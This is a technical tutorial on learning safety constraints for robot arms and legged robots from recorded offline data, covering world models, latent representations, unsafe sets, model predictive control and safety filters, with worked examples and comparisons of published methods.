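# Learning safety constraints from offline data and planning robot motion under them

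## The problem and the pipeline in outline

Engineers usually give a robot its safety rules as formulas, such as a maximum joint angle or a minimum distance from a person. When nobody can write a rule as a formula, engineers can use offline data instead, which here means recordings of the robot at work, all made before training starts. They train neural networks on these recordings to predict the result of an action and to recognise a failure. A planning program then picks actions whose predicted results avoid failure.

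In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) set a Franka Research 3, a research arm with seven joints, the task of lifting an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Whether a sweet has left the bag cannot be computed from the seven joint angles. It depends on where the sweets lie inside the bag, which the cameras cannot see, and on how the soft bag, the gripper and the table push against each other. Yet anyone can recognize a spill from a picture of the table. Avoiding spills is an implicit constraint as *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the term, meaning that a function to check it has to be learned, whereas an explicit constraint has a closed-form expression that a program can check.

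The obvious way to learn such a function is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each and adjusts its behaviour. To learn that pulling sharply on the closed end of the bag is a mistake, the program has to do it, and someone then has to refill the bag with sweets. A mistake that breaks the robot is much worse, so Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, ask for safety during learning as well as afterwards.

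Training on recordings carries no such risk because the learning program never interacts with the real environment, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The method still involves violations, but they happen during data collection, before any learned controller moves the arm. For the bag task, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random movements, 150 clean lifts, and 150 lifts that spilled candy on the table.

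### The problem in symbols

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) states the problem in a form that fits most of this work. At time t the world is in a state xₜ, which includes things the robot cannot see, such as the positions of the sweets. The robot receives an observation oₜ (camera images, joint readings) and takes an action uₜ. A reward r(xₜ, uₜ) measures progress on the task. The world then moves to a new state xₜ₊₁ with unknown probabilities that depend on xₜ and uₜ.

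The failure set F contains all states that are themselves violations. A marker κₜ equals 1 if xₜ₊₁ lies in F and 0 otherwise; in Younger's version a violation also ends the run. The fixed dataset D consists of records (o, u, r, κ, d, o′), where d marks the end of a run and o′ is the next observation. From D alone, the engineer looks for a controller that

maximises E[ Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ) ] subject to κₜ = 0 for every t ≥ 0.

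Here E is the expected value and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Younger adds five assumptions. The data must contain violations as well as safe behaviour. A single observation must contain everything needed to predict what comes next. Every starting state must allow some way to avoid failure indefinitely. The permitted actions must form a convex and bounded set, such as all motor commands between −1 and 1. Each observation must include a measurement of the distance to the nearest violation. This last assumption is reasonable for the simulated point robot in Younger's experiments, which drives forward, turns, and senses obstacles by lidar. The bag example violates at least two of the five assumptions, because a still picture does not show how fast the bag is moving and no sensor measures the distance to a spill.

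### What "safe" can mean

The condition κₜ = 0 for every t is the strictest reading of "safe": no violation, ever. A looser reading puts a limit δ on the probability that a run of H steps contains any violation at all:

P( xₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ H ) ≤ δ.

The limit covers the whole run, which is a much stronger requirement than the probabilistic level of safety that Brunke and colleagues define for each step. If a lift takes 100 steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, only about 37% of lifts end without a spill.

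In the loosest common reading of a safety constraint, each step has a cost c(xₜ, uₜ), and the average total cost per run must stay below a budget ξ. A decision problem with this kind of budget is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). This formulation suits costs that accumulate. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty.

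Robots that spill at very different rates can meet the same budget on expected cost. Suppose each time step with sweets on the table has a cost of 1 and the budget is 5. A robot that spills in one run out of ten and leaves the sweets lying for 50 steps meets the budget exactly. So does a robot that spills in every run if somebody clears the table after five steps. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violating steps. An engineer can therefore keep the probability of a spill to at most 1% by setting the budget to 0.01 steps. But this also rules out a robot that spills once in a thousand runs and leaves the sweets for 50 steps, since its average is 0.05. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a suitable cost can imply a probability limit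 but that the two formulations are not equivalent. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) reports that, in practice, CMDP methods often have trouble enforcing a bound on the chance of reaching unsafe regions.

The difference vanishes if the first violation costs 1 and ends the run, because no run can then cost more than 1, and the undiscounted average cost is the share of runs with a violation. Younger's experiments are set up this way. The formula in the problem statement forbids every violation, but the planner still had one in 21% of episodes in the main comparison.

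The choice of reading depends on the consequences of a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic and soft ones where the robot can recover. Hard constraints require accurate models and lead to cautious behaviour. A ready-made offline algorithm comes with its own reading, which is worth checking before use. Of the six offline methods that Wachi and colleagues list, five use the cumulative budget and the sixth limits the average cost at each step. None directly limits the probability of a violation.

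### From the log to the finished system

The first step is to log data. A person steers the arm, or a program moves it at random, while a computer stores images and commands at a fixed rate (15 images a second for the bag). The log must include bad outcomes such as spills, because a model trained without them has no basis for predicting them.

Next, an encoder network compresses the camera images into a latent state, because a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels holds 49,152 numbers, far too many to plan with comfortably. The latent state had 544 numbers in one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations. A second network, the world model, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Feeding each prediction back into the model gives a forecast several steps long. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) also appends the changes between successive encoded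 images, so that the latent state carries information about motion.

The third step is to learn the constraint. In the bag task, people marked the recorded frames that showed a spill, and a small network learned to give those frames negative scores and all others positive scores. The latent states with negative scores are the learned failure set. Younger instead trains a network on measured distances, which gives the planner a warning that strengthens as the robot approaches an obstacle.

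The failure set is not enough on its own, because it contains only states in which the sweets have already spilled. After a hard enough pull, a spill is certain even before any sweets come out. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as the fact that actions that violate nothing now can lead to states from which disaster is unavoidable. The pipeline therefore extends the failure set to the unsafe set, which contains every state from which a violation can no longer be avoided. It computes this set backwards from failure, counting a state as unsafe if every available action leads to an unsafe state.

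A planner then runs candidate action sequences through the world model and looks for one that earns a high reward while keeping the predicted states on the safe side of the learned boundary.

The predictions will be somewhat wrong, so the engineers calibrate them by comparing them with recordings kept out of training and enlarging the safety margin to match the errors. Nath and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, which uses these errors to set a threshold that a new error will stay under with a chosen probability.

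While the robot is running, a monitor compares forecasts with what happens and checks whether the planner has found an acceptable plan. If the planner has not found one, a fallback controller should take over, for instance by braking or setting the bag down. Younger's planner has no fallback, and most of its violations followed plans that the learned model had already flagged as unsafe.

The final step is to test the whole system from new starting positions and count violations, because good scores for the separate networks do not show that the whole system is safe. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances because errors in the world model, the failure classifier and the computed unsafe set can combine. They leave open how the errors carry over from one to the next.

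### Planning a few steps ahead

Most planners in this field use model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead (the horizon), executes only the first action, and plans again from the new observation.

A made-up example with a horizon of three steps shows why the replanning matters. The arm can raise the bag by 0, 2 or 4 cm per step. It earns more reward the higher the bag gets, with earlier centimetres counting slightly more. The "stir" is a number that describes how agitated the sweets are. The world model predicts that in each step the stir halves and then grows by the number of centimetres lifted. Sweets fly out if the stir goes above 6.

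The bag starts at rest with a stir of 0. Lifting it 4, 4 and 4 cm would give stirs of 4, 6 and 7 and cause a spill at the third step, so the planner discards that sequence. Lifting it 4, 4 and 2 cm gives stirs of 4, 6 and 5, which is allowed, and raises the bag by 10 cm. The sequence 4, 2, 4 is also allowed and reaches the same height, but it gains the height later, so the planner chooses 4, 4, 2 and executes the first 4 cm lift.

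The new observation shows a stir of 5, where the model had predicted 4. The next action in the old plan, another 4 cm, would raise the stir to 6.5 and spill the sweets. The controller has discarded the rest of that plan and plans again from 5. The best permitted sequence is now 2, 2, 2, so the controller lifts the bag by 2 cm.

In the toy example, the arm can always stop and let the sweets settle. Once a real bag has begun to tip, stopping may not prevent a spill, so a three-step plan can be free of violations even though the sweets spill at step four. A longer horizon helps (Younger tries 10, 20 and 30 steps) but takes more computing time, which is one reason to work out the unsafe set beforehand.

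### Three ways to use a learned constraint

Younger and Nath et al. both put the constraint inside the planner, so that one optimisation handles the task and safety together. The robot can then choose a gentler grasp early on because the plan predicts a problem later. The safety margin is also easy to adjust because it enters only at planning time. Younger tried five margins, from 0 to 0.5 metres, on the same trained networks. However, at a horizon of 10 steps, Younger's planner needs 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per action, which is too slow for an arm that receives 15 commands a second.

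A safety filter leaves the task to some other controller, which may be a person with a remote control. In Nakamura and colleagues' version, the world model predicts what the proposed action would do one step ahead. If the predicted state scores above a small safety threshold, the action goes through. Otherwise the filter replaces it with an action from a separate safety policy, a learned rule for getting away from danger. The filter ran at 15 actions a second and reduced spilling by both a human operator and a badly trained policy. However, it steps in at the last moment, and its replacement action does not take the task into account. Mestres and colleagues similarly object that filters can guarantee safety but do not address how to optimise a policy under the constraint.

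A filter may do some planning of its own, so it can be hard to distinguish from a planner. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) builds on MPC theory to filter the commands of learned controllers and human operators. Its method is a filter because the controller or operator still decides what the robot is trying to do. A good filter also avoids intervening unnecessarily, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of situations in which each one does not intervene.

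The remaining option involves no planning while the robot runs. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) first learns a conservatively safe policy from the fixed data, then trains for reward within the constraints that policy implies. The finished policy maps observations directly to actions, which is fast. But the safety rule is part of the trained weights, so a stricter margin would normally require retraining.

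### Purely offline, or offline first

All three designs can use only the recorded data or go on to collect more. In purely offline work the dataset is closed, and nothing the robot does later changes the networks. Other projects start from recordings and then update the robot's world model or safety policy from new experience. The difference matters most where the recorded data are sparse. Younger warns that an optimiser steers towards inputs for which a learned model wrongly predicts high reward or complete safety. A robot that keeps learning can correct such errors, though it may commit another violation in the process, while a closed dataset leaves them uncorrected.

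Some methods are only partly offline. Nakamura and colleagues compute their safety filter inside a frozen world model, with no further interaction. For the bag task, they trained that model only on recordings. In their simulated task of lifting a block from between two others, however, the world model was not learned offline, since 90% of each training batch came from runs of a policy trained in the simulator.

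## Collecting the data, and how much robot time it saves

In a purely offline project, the robot cannot go back to record missing data, so the engineer has to decide before logging what the networks will need. Besides ordinary operation, the log should contain near misses, violations (or a substitute for them) and recoveries, in which the robot gets out of a dangerous state before anything goes wrong.

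### What each kind of recording is for

Data from ordinary operation trains the world model on how the robot moves toward its goal, and gives the constraint network its examples of harmless states. The variety of this data matters. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, compared four kinds of log on three simulated robots: runs by an untrained controller, a half-trained one and a fully trained expert, and a mixture from all stages of training. The mixture produced the best controllers, with the expert's log close behind. Li and colleagues attribute the mixture's advantage to its wide range of states and actions, and think the expert's log ties the resulting controller too closely to one way of moving.

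Near misses show where the boundary of the failure set lies. In the toy example with the bag, sweets fly out when the stir goes above 6, but a network has to learn that number from recordings. If the stir stays below 3 in every clean lift and exceeds 9 in every spill, any threshold between 3 and 9 fits the log, and a planner that uses 8 will spill sweets. A clean lift at 5.5 and a spill at 6.5 would narrow the range to one unit. Younger gives such records extra weight in training. A state at the edge of a hazard counts nearly five times as much as one a metre away, and a state 20 cm away counts about two and a half times as much.

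Violations in the log serve as examples of failure, and having too few of them can make the trained controller less safe. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *FOSP*, trained controllers for a simulated point robot on logs with different proportions of safe and unsafe driving. Controllers trained on mostly safe logs earned high rewards but often violated the constraints, while those trained on mostly unsafe logs hardly explored. Cao and colleagues attribute both problems to the world model, which predicts the cost of an action badly when the log is unbalanced. Larger logs with the standard proportions produced better and safer controllers.

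Sometimes the engineer cannot let the robot violate constraints and needs a substitute for data on violations. Distance measurements are one, because a robot that passes a hazard at 5 cm records how close it came without touching anything. Li and colleagues instead used disagreement between predictions. Their log from a real ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, contained no falls or collisions. They trained five prediction heads on it and lowered the reward wherever the heads disagreed about the next state. Because every recording shows competent walking, disagreement tends to occur at the edge of the recorded behaviour, and the penalty keeps the new controller within that behaviour.

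This penalises what is unfamiliar, which is only a rough stand-in for what is dangerous. The results also depend on the weight of the penalty. In simulated tests with a weight of 0.5 or less, the controllers exploited errors in the model, and the robot collided with things or could not walk. With a weight of 2 or more, it stood still or shuffled. A weight of 1 worked. The model predicted high rewards for the controllers that failed, so someone had to run the controllers outside the model to find out which ones worked. On a real project, those runs count as robot time.

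Recorded recoveries show which dangerous states the robot can still escape. At a stir of 5, the toy bag spills if the arm lifts it another 4 cm, but if the arm holds still, the stir falls to 2.5. If every recorded run that reached 5 kept lifting, the log contains no evidence that the robot can recover from this state. A method that relies only on recorded actions will then treat the state as unrecoverable, and the robot will turn back too early. Letting the world model extrapolate may reveal the real recovery, but it may also produce one that works only in the model.

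Some algorithms depend on data showing what the robot did after a violation. *Divide and Conquer*, by Zhu, Ying and Wei, presents SEVPO, a method that maximises reward in states it identifies as safe and looks for the escape route with the lowest cost everywhere else. It has to get such routes from the data. Younger cuts every run at its first violation, which deletes whatever the robot did next. That suits an experiment in which a violation ends the run, but training an arm to back away after touching a block requires the deleted part.

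### Keeping the log usable

Even a log with the right contents can produce faulty training data if it doesn't mark where each episode ends. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the released code and sample recording for the ANYmal model. The recording holds 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of simulated walking, in ten episodes. The column meant to mark where an episode ends is zero throughout, so the code built 352 of its 9,961 training windows across the boundary between two episodes. In those windows, the robot seems to jump from the end of one episode to the start of the next. Singh found no measurable harm from this, but such a window can also carry rows from a held-out episode into training.

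A timing error in the released evaluation code did more damage. Each row of the file contains a state and the command that produced it, but the code paired each state with the command from the previous row, which is 20 milliseconds off. This raised the one-step prediction error by 55%. Singh noticed the mistake because all twelve joint commands are exactly zero in the rows where an episode restarts, and a trained controller would not output that. Plots of the data would not have shown the error. An engineer can avoid it by noting, for every signal, whether the value belongs to the start or the end of the time step.

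The log also needs a record of which runs were used for training, because calibration depends on distinguishing them from held-out runs. The developers published no such record for their trained model, so Singh could not call any test of it held out.

### Adding up the robot time

Offline training itself uses no robot time at all, and from this it is a short step to the claim that the whole approach saves interaction. That claim needs a full account. If several systems share a log, the robot time for each one is

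(T_driver + T_log) / n + T_calibration + T_tuning + T_tests.

T_driver is the robot time spent training the controller that drove the robot during logging, and it is zero if a person drove with a joystick. T_log is the robot time spent logging, and n is the number of systems that use the log. The remaining terms are the robot time spent on calibration runs, later fine-tuning and tests.

Younger's experiments give most of the numbers for a worked example. They use recordings made in the simulator Safety-Gymnasium and taken from DSRL, a public benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning. In both tasks, a point robot drives from goal to goal and must keep out of circular hazards. The harder task has more hazards, and also vases that the robot must not touch.

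The dataset for the easier task has 2,022 runs of 1,000 steps each, or about 2.02 million steps. Cutting each run at its first violation leaves about 0.88 million. The same cut reduces the harder task's 3,442 runs from 3.44 million steps to about 1.15 million. At ten steps a second, a real robot would need 24 hours to record the shortened runs for the easier task and 32 hours for the harder one. Recording the runs at full length, as the simulator did, would take 56 and 96 hours.

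Driving is only part of the time needed to collect the data. On the harder task, 3,113 of the 3,442 runs contain at least one violation. The shortened log has one violation for every 37 seconds of driving. If each reset took someone a minute, resets would add 52 hours, far more than the driving time. Yet violations make up less than 0.3% of the recorded steps, so examples of failure are rare in the network's training data even though most runs fail.

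Training then adds no robot time, and neither does validation, for which Younger sets aside 10% of the runs. A robot working in a different room would need new calibration runs there. Testing does add robot time. Younger runs each configuration for 30 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, which takes up to 50 minutes at ten steps a second, so testing one model with five safety margins takes up to 4.2 hours. An engineer could hardly skip these tests, because the safest margin differed between models and only the tests showed which it was.

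SafeDreamer, introduced by Huang and colleagues in 2024, learns its world model online, while the robot acts. It extends DreamerV3, a general method for learning in a world model, with a network that predicts cost. Cao and colleagues trained it for 0.5 million steps on a camera version of the easier task, and its average cost at the end was 0.6 per episode. Two older algorithms without a world model, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, trained for 10 million steps and ended with average costs of 45 and 29. A method can therefore achieve much of the saving in interaction over these two algorithms without offline data.

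At ten steps a second, SafeDreamer's half million steps would take about 14 hours, a quarter of the 56 hours in the log. But Younger trained five models for the easier task on the same recordings, which brings the logging down to about 11 hours per model. Testing at five margins raises the total to as much as 15 hours per model, about the same as SafeDreamer before its own tests. This total leaves out T_driver because the logging controllers are unknown.

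The comparison is also rough because one robot navigates by camera and the other by lidar, and the two experiments treat violations differently. Cao and colleagues repeat each chosen action four times. If their figure of half a million refers to chosen actions rather than simulator steps, SafeDreamer used about as many steps as the whole log contains. The comparison therefore doesn't support a general claim that offline learning needs less interaction, though it does need less for the second and later systems trained on the same log.

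### Going back to the robot after training

FOSP trains a world model and a controller on recordings, freezes that controller, and then trains a second one on the robot's new runs. At each step, each controller proposes an action. The program picks one at random, with better odds for the action expected to bring more reward and fewer safety violations, so the frozen controller can take over where the new one is still poor.

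On five simulated tasks, training first on existing recordings produced safer controllers with higher reward than training online alone, for the same amount of new interaction. These controllers had an average cost of 7.6 per episode after the offline stage and 0.54 after 0.5 million further steps in the simulator. SafeDreamer, trained without recordings for the same number of online steps, had an average cost of 1.77 and an average reward of about 13, compared with 16 for the controllers that started from recordings.

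This log has 600 runs per task, in equal parts from a random controller, a safe one and an unsafe one. Cao and colleagues trained SafeDreamer to get the safe controller and DreamerV3 to get the unsafe one, which they report took 1.5 million steps per task. The simulator therefore ran three times as many steps as in the online comparison before it recorded the first run by a trained controller. A third of the log also has to come from a controller that already solves the task safely. This doesn't matter for comparing algorithms, but an engineer who had such a controller might not need the rest of the pipeline.

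Simply continuing the training online does not work well either. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) identifies two causes. The first is that the estimates of future reward and cost are wrong when the online stage begins, because costs are rare in the recordings and the two stages pursue different objectives. The second is that the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily a violation counts against reward, is hard to carry over. The paper's method, Marvel, corrects the estimates before the robot moves and then adjusts the multiplier by feedback during fine-tuning. An engineer who intends to train online should plan for this step, since the new violations will happen on the robot.

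### Logs from physical robots

Cao and colleagues also tested FOSP on a Franka Panda arm, which had to reach a target inside a 25 by 25 cm square without touching the blocks in its way. A person steered the arm through 200 runs of 80 records each, 16,000 records in all, which would take less than half an hour at ten records a second. The arm touched an obstacle in 50 of the runs. After offline training, the team gave it three new tasks, one with differently shaped obstacles, one with a different target and one with an additional obstacle.

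In 20 tests on each of the three tasks, the arm hit an obstacle in 50%, 50% and 60% of the runs. It then practised each task 40 times, and the networks were updated after each run. (The paper mentions 40 trials in one place and 40 gradient steps in another, which probably means the same thing.) After this practice, the collision rates fell to 20%, 30% and 20%, and the share of runs that reached the target rose from 40%, 30% and 20% to 65%, 60% and 50%.

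| Use of the arm | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Original log | 200 | 50 |
| Tests before fine-tuning | 60 | 32 |
| Fine-tuning | 120 | about 50 |
| Tests after fine-tuning | 60 | 14 |
| Total | 440 | about 146 |

The figure of 50 for fine-tuning assumes that the reported rates of 40%, 45% and 40% hold for all 40 runs on each task. If so, the original log accounts for less than half of the runs and about a third of the violations. Fine-tuning on the real arm caused as many collisions as collecting the log had, although Cao and colleagues introduce FOSP as a way to move from offline training to online fine-tuning without constraint violations.

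The improvement looks real, since a fall from 32 violations to 14 in 60 tests would be unlikely by chance. Twenty tests are too few to judge a single task, such as the second, where violations fell from 10 to 6. The method also used only 40 practice runs per task, which is very few for reinforcement learning. The arm still hit something in almost a quarter of the final tests, which is tolerable with light blocks on a table but in few other settings.

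The ANYmal study had a larger log and no second stage. Li and colleagues recorded about one hour of walking on the real robot (180,000 transitions at 50 per second) and trained a controller from these recordings without a physics simulator. For comparison, the training settings they list for the world model give 6 million transitions, which would be 33 hours of walking. They believe one hour was enough largely because the recordings are uniform, so the model only has to be accurate within a narrow range of good behaviour.

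An expert controller operated ANYmal during that hour, so the robot could already walk when logging began. The experiment shows that a new controller can be learned from recordings alone, but it provides little evidence of how much robot time a team would need if it had no working controller. It also can't show a reduction in violations, because the log contains no falls and the new controller can at best match it. In describing the hardware experiment, Li and colleagues refer to a video of the robot walking but give no count of falls.

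Singh's audit gives reason for caution about smaller logs. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced controllers that fell over or stood still in a separate physics simulation. The released sample contains no falls, but it is also tiny. Its main training portion has 7,991 transitions, or 0.13% of 6 million transitions, so the audit cannot show whether the lack of falls or the small amount of data caused the failures. The lack of falls matters because the learned simulator uses a separate network to detect whether the robot has fallen, and the sample gave that network no examples of a fall.

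Zhu and colleagues report training a third physical robot, a Unitree Go2 quadruped, for dynamic environments using only offline data. They present it as a demonstration of SEVPO's "potential for safety-critical robotics". It is a working example, but their summary gives no log size or violation counts for it, so the summary doesn't show how much robot time the method saved.

### When it helps to have the violations early

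Whether it helps to have the violations during logging and not during training depends on where the recordings come from.

A violation in a simulator uses only computing time. The same is true when a controller is trained online in that simulator, so a purely simulated log saves no wear on a robot. Simulated failures are more useful as a supplement to real recordings of ordinary operation. Li and colleagues suggest adding simulated data where real data are too thin, but point out that this brings back the dependence on a physics simulator they had set out to remove. A simulation of a soft bag full of sweets is likely to be least accurate just when the bag tips.

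The gain is clearest when the logs were already recorded for another purpose. If a warehouse has a year of recordings from its robot arms, they already include dropped parcels, and training a safety rule on them causes no further damage. The logs still have to meet the requirements above, and old ones often fail for simple reasons, such as a camera that has since moved or commands that were never stored.

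Supervised collection lies in between, because the violations are new but a person decides how they happen. The operator of the Franka arm could touch a light block slowly, ready to stop the arm. Supervision can also prevent violations. On ANYmal, a program drew random walking commands and calculated where each would take the robot. If the end point lay outside a rectangular boundary, the program drew another command, and after several failed attempts it sent the robot back towards the centre. An online learner can practise within the same boundary with the same person watching, but logging has the advantage that a person, rather than a half-trained controller, chooses the speed and moment of contact.

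The same control makes the recordings less realistic. A network trained on slow touches has to extrapolate to the fast collisions that matter later. Padded obstacles let the engineer record some contacts at working speed. If a violation would do serious harm no matter who is steering, as with hot liquid near a person, recording it first gains nothing. The engineer then needs a harmless substitute, such as cold water and a dummy, and has to check that the robot's sensors register it the same way as the real thing.

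## Learning a compact state and a model of how it changes

Once the log is complete, the engineer trains an encoder and a transition model, which every later step relies on. The encoder E computes the latent state z = E(o), and the transition model f predicts the next latent state, ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, uₜ), where the hat marks a prediction. Many papers call the two together a "world model".

Nobody knows the true state of the bag of sweets, so there is no correct latent state z to train against. The engineer has to choose a substitute target, which largely determines what information about the world z contains.

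### Rebuilding the image

A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs the encoder with a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into an image. For each latent number, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread. The program draws a random z from this distribution q(z | o), the decoder turns it into an image ô, and training reduces

‖o − ô‖² + β KL( q(z | o) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term is the pixel error. The second, weighted by β, measures how far q is from a standard normal distribution and makes the encoder less likely to place similar images far apart in the latent space.

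A VAE encodes each image separately, so its latent state doesn't capture motion. The recurrent state-space model (RSSM), used in DreamerV3, adds a memory. Its latent state has a random part and a deterministic part, which serves as the memory and which a recurrent network updates from the previous latent state and the last action. The random part is drawn from a distribution. When a new image arrives, the encoder computes this distribution from the image and the memory. During planning no new images arrive, so the transition model has to compute it from the memory alone. Training therefore reduces the gap between the encoder's distribution and the transition model's, along with the pixel error. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used an RSSM with 512 deterministic and 32 random numbers for a robot that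 heats wax.

The weakness of this approach is that it weights every pixel equally. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) object in *Sensorimotor World Models* that it makes a model capture background details that often don't matter for control. In the bag task, the model could also lose details that do matter. A single sweet on the table might cover 30 of the 16,384 pixels in a small image, so leaving it out would barely increase the decoder's reconstruction error, while a change in the lighting affects thousands of pixels. Kim and colleagues partly address this by training the failure classifier together with the RSSM, so that mistakes in recognising a violation also change the encoder.

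### Predicting the features of a pretrained network

DINO-WM, which Nakamura and colleagues used for the bag, encodes each image with a frozen copy of DINOv2, a vision network already trained on more than 100 million images. It trains only the transition model, which learns to predict the features that DINOv2 will output for the next image.

These features are large. Kim and colleagues built a similar model on the newer DINOv3, which divides an image into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The total is 75,264 numbers, more than in a raw colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) report that a latent state of 192 numbers made planning up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM. They also point out that a frozen encoder limits the latent state to distinctions the pretrained network already makes.

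### Training the encoder from scratch

LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Its encoder and transition model train together, and the transition model learns to predict the encoder's output for the next image, so the system needs no decoder. The model has about 15 million parameters and trains from images and actions alone in a few hours on a single graphics card.

Maes and colleagues train it to predict one step ahead. Nath and colleagues, who build on LeWorldModel, feed each prediction back into the model for K = 5 steps and reduce the average error

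L_pred = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ‖², with k running from 1 to K.

A planner also feeds predictions back into the model. If K = 1, the transition model trains only on latent states that come from real images, so its own slightly wrong predictions are unfamiliar input. On Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, Nath and colleagues' planner reached the goal in 83.5% of runs with the five-step loss and in 24.5% with the one-step loss.

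This loss is exactly zero if the encoder maps every image to the same point and the transition model always outputs that point. This is called collapse, and it makes the latent state useless because a clean table and a table covered in sweets are then represented identically. A VAE can't collapse this way because no decoder can rebuild different images from one point, and DINO-WM can't because its encoder is fixed.

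A JEPA therefore needs something else in its training to prevent collapse. LeWorldModel uses a loss term called SIGReg, which pushes the latent states in a training batch towards a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Testing for this distribution directly in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and applies a test of normality to each projection. An older method, PLDM, penalises low variance and correlated dimensions, but its loss has seven terms that the engineer must balance. Other JEPAs compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

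SIGReg does not suit all data. LeWorldModel did worse than DINO-WM and PLDM on Two-Room, the simplest of its four test tasks, in which an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that data with so little variety cannot fill a 192-dimensional normal distribution. A log of one arm repeating one task may have the same problem. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) argues more generally against SIGReg because it imposes the same geometry whatever the environment.

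Ivashkov and colleagues prevent collapse with a third network, which takes two successive latent states and predicts the action that led from one to the other. If all latent states were identical, the network could do no better than predict the average action, so any better score shows that the encoder has kept some information. They tested this in a toy world with one dot that the actions move and another that moves at random. The latent state kept information about the first dot but not the second. This filtering, which they regard as an advantage, may be a serious fault for a safety constraint, because a person walking past the robot also moves independently of its actions.

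Even without collapse, the latent state may lack what the planner needs. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AVL-JEPA* that SIGReg only checks how the latent states are spread overall. An encoder that records the background in detail, but nothing about how actions move objects, can pass this check if the backgrounds vary enough. Qiao and colleagues trained LeWorldModel to recover the actions as well, and to make the same predictions with and without slight image noise. On Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, success under stronger noise rose from 15.3% to 81.5%. *Temporally Centered SIGReg Improves LeWorldModel Representations for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) applies SIGReg to the latent states after subtracting their average over time, so that permanent features of the scene don't take up all the variance.

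Published rankings are not much help in choosing between these methods. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel beat DINO-WM and PLDM on Reacher. When Nath and colleagues ran the same three methods, LeWorldModel came last with 17% success, against 24.5% for DINO-WM and 40.5% for PLDM. Their test required the arm to complete the whole task rather than a short segment, which gives errors more time to build up. An engineer would do better to compare candidates on held-out recordings of the actual robot, over the horizon the planner will use.

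### What planning needs besides accuracy

A planner needs a latent state that contains velocity, which a single still image doesn't show. An RSSM can keep velocity in its memory, and Kim and colleagues' DINOv3 model takes the last three time steps as input. Nath and colleagues' model appends the change between successive latent states, zₜ − zₜ₋₁. A variant of their model that predicted from a two-step history instead reached the goal on Reacher in only 1% of runs. Two successive latent states hold the same information as one state and its change, so missing velocity can't fully explain that result, and the form in which the planner gets the information seems to matter too.

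Smoothness matters because some planners use the transition model's derivatives to work out how a small change in an action would change the result. With the same model on Reacher, Nath and colleagues' derivative-based planner succeeded in 83.5% of runs, while a planner that samples action sequences at random succeeded in 57%. For two other tasks, Nath and colleagues also penalise bends in the path through latent space. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between successive steps, so it is zero for a straight path. But contact between objects is abrupt, and a model that smooths it out will mispredict the moment when the bag catches on the table.

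The model should also not react too strongly to small differences in its input, because during planning that input already contains errors.

### How prediction errors grow

The Lipschitz constant L of the transition model limits how far apart its predictions can be for two different latent states:

‖f(z, u) − f(z′, u)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖.

Let e be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct latent state, and let dₖ be the distance between the predicted and the true latent state after k steps. The forecast starts from a real image, so d₀ = 0. At each further step, the model magnifies the existing error by at most L and adds a new error of at most e:

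dₖ₊₁ ≤ L dₖ + e.

Hence d₁ ≤ e, d₂ ≤ e(1 + L) and d₃ ≤ e(1 + L + L²). After H steps, the geometric series gives

d_H ≤ e (1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = e (L^H − 1) / (L − 1),

or simply eH if L = 1. With e = 0.01 and a horizon of 10 steps, the limit is 0.26 for L = 1.2 and 1.13 for L = 1.5.

| L | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1.87 |
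| 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 66.5 |

Whether 1.13 is a large error depends on the scale of the latent space. If SIGReg works as intended, each latent number has a variance of 1, and two unrelated states in n dimensions are typically about √(2n) apart. That distance is 3.2 for the five-number encoding that Nath and colleagues use on Reacher, and 19.6 for LeWorldModel's 192 numbers. For safety, it is more important how the error compares with the distance to the failure set.

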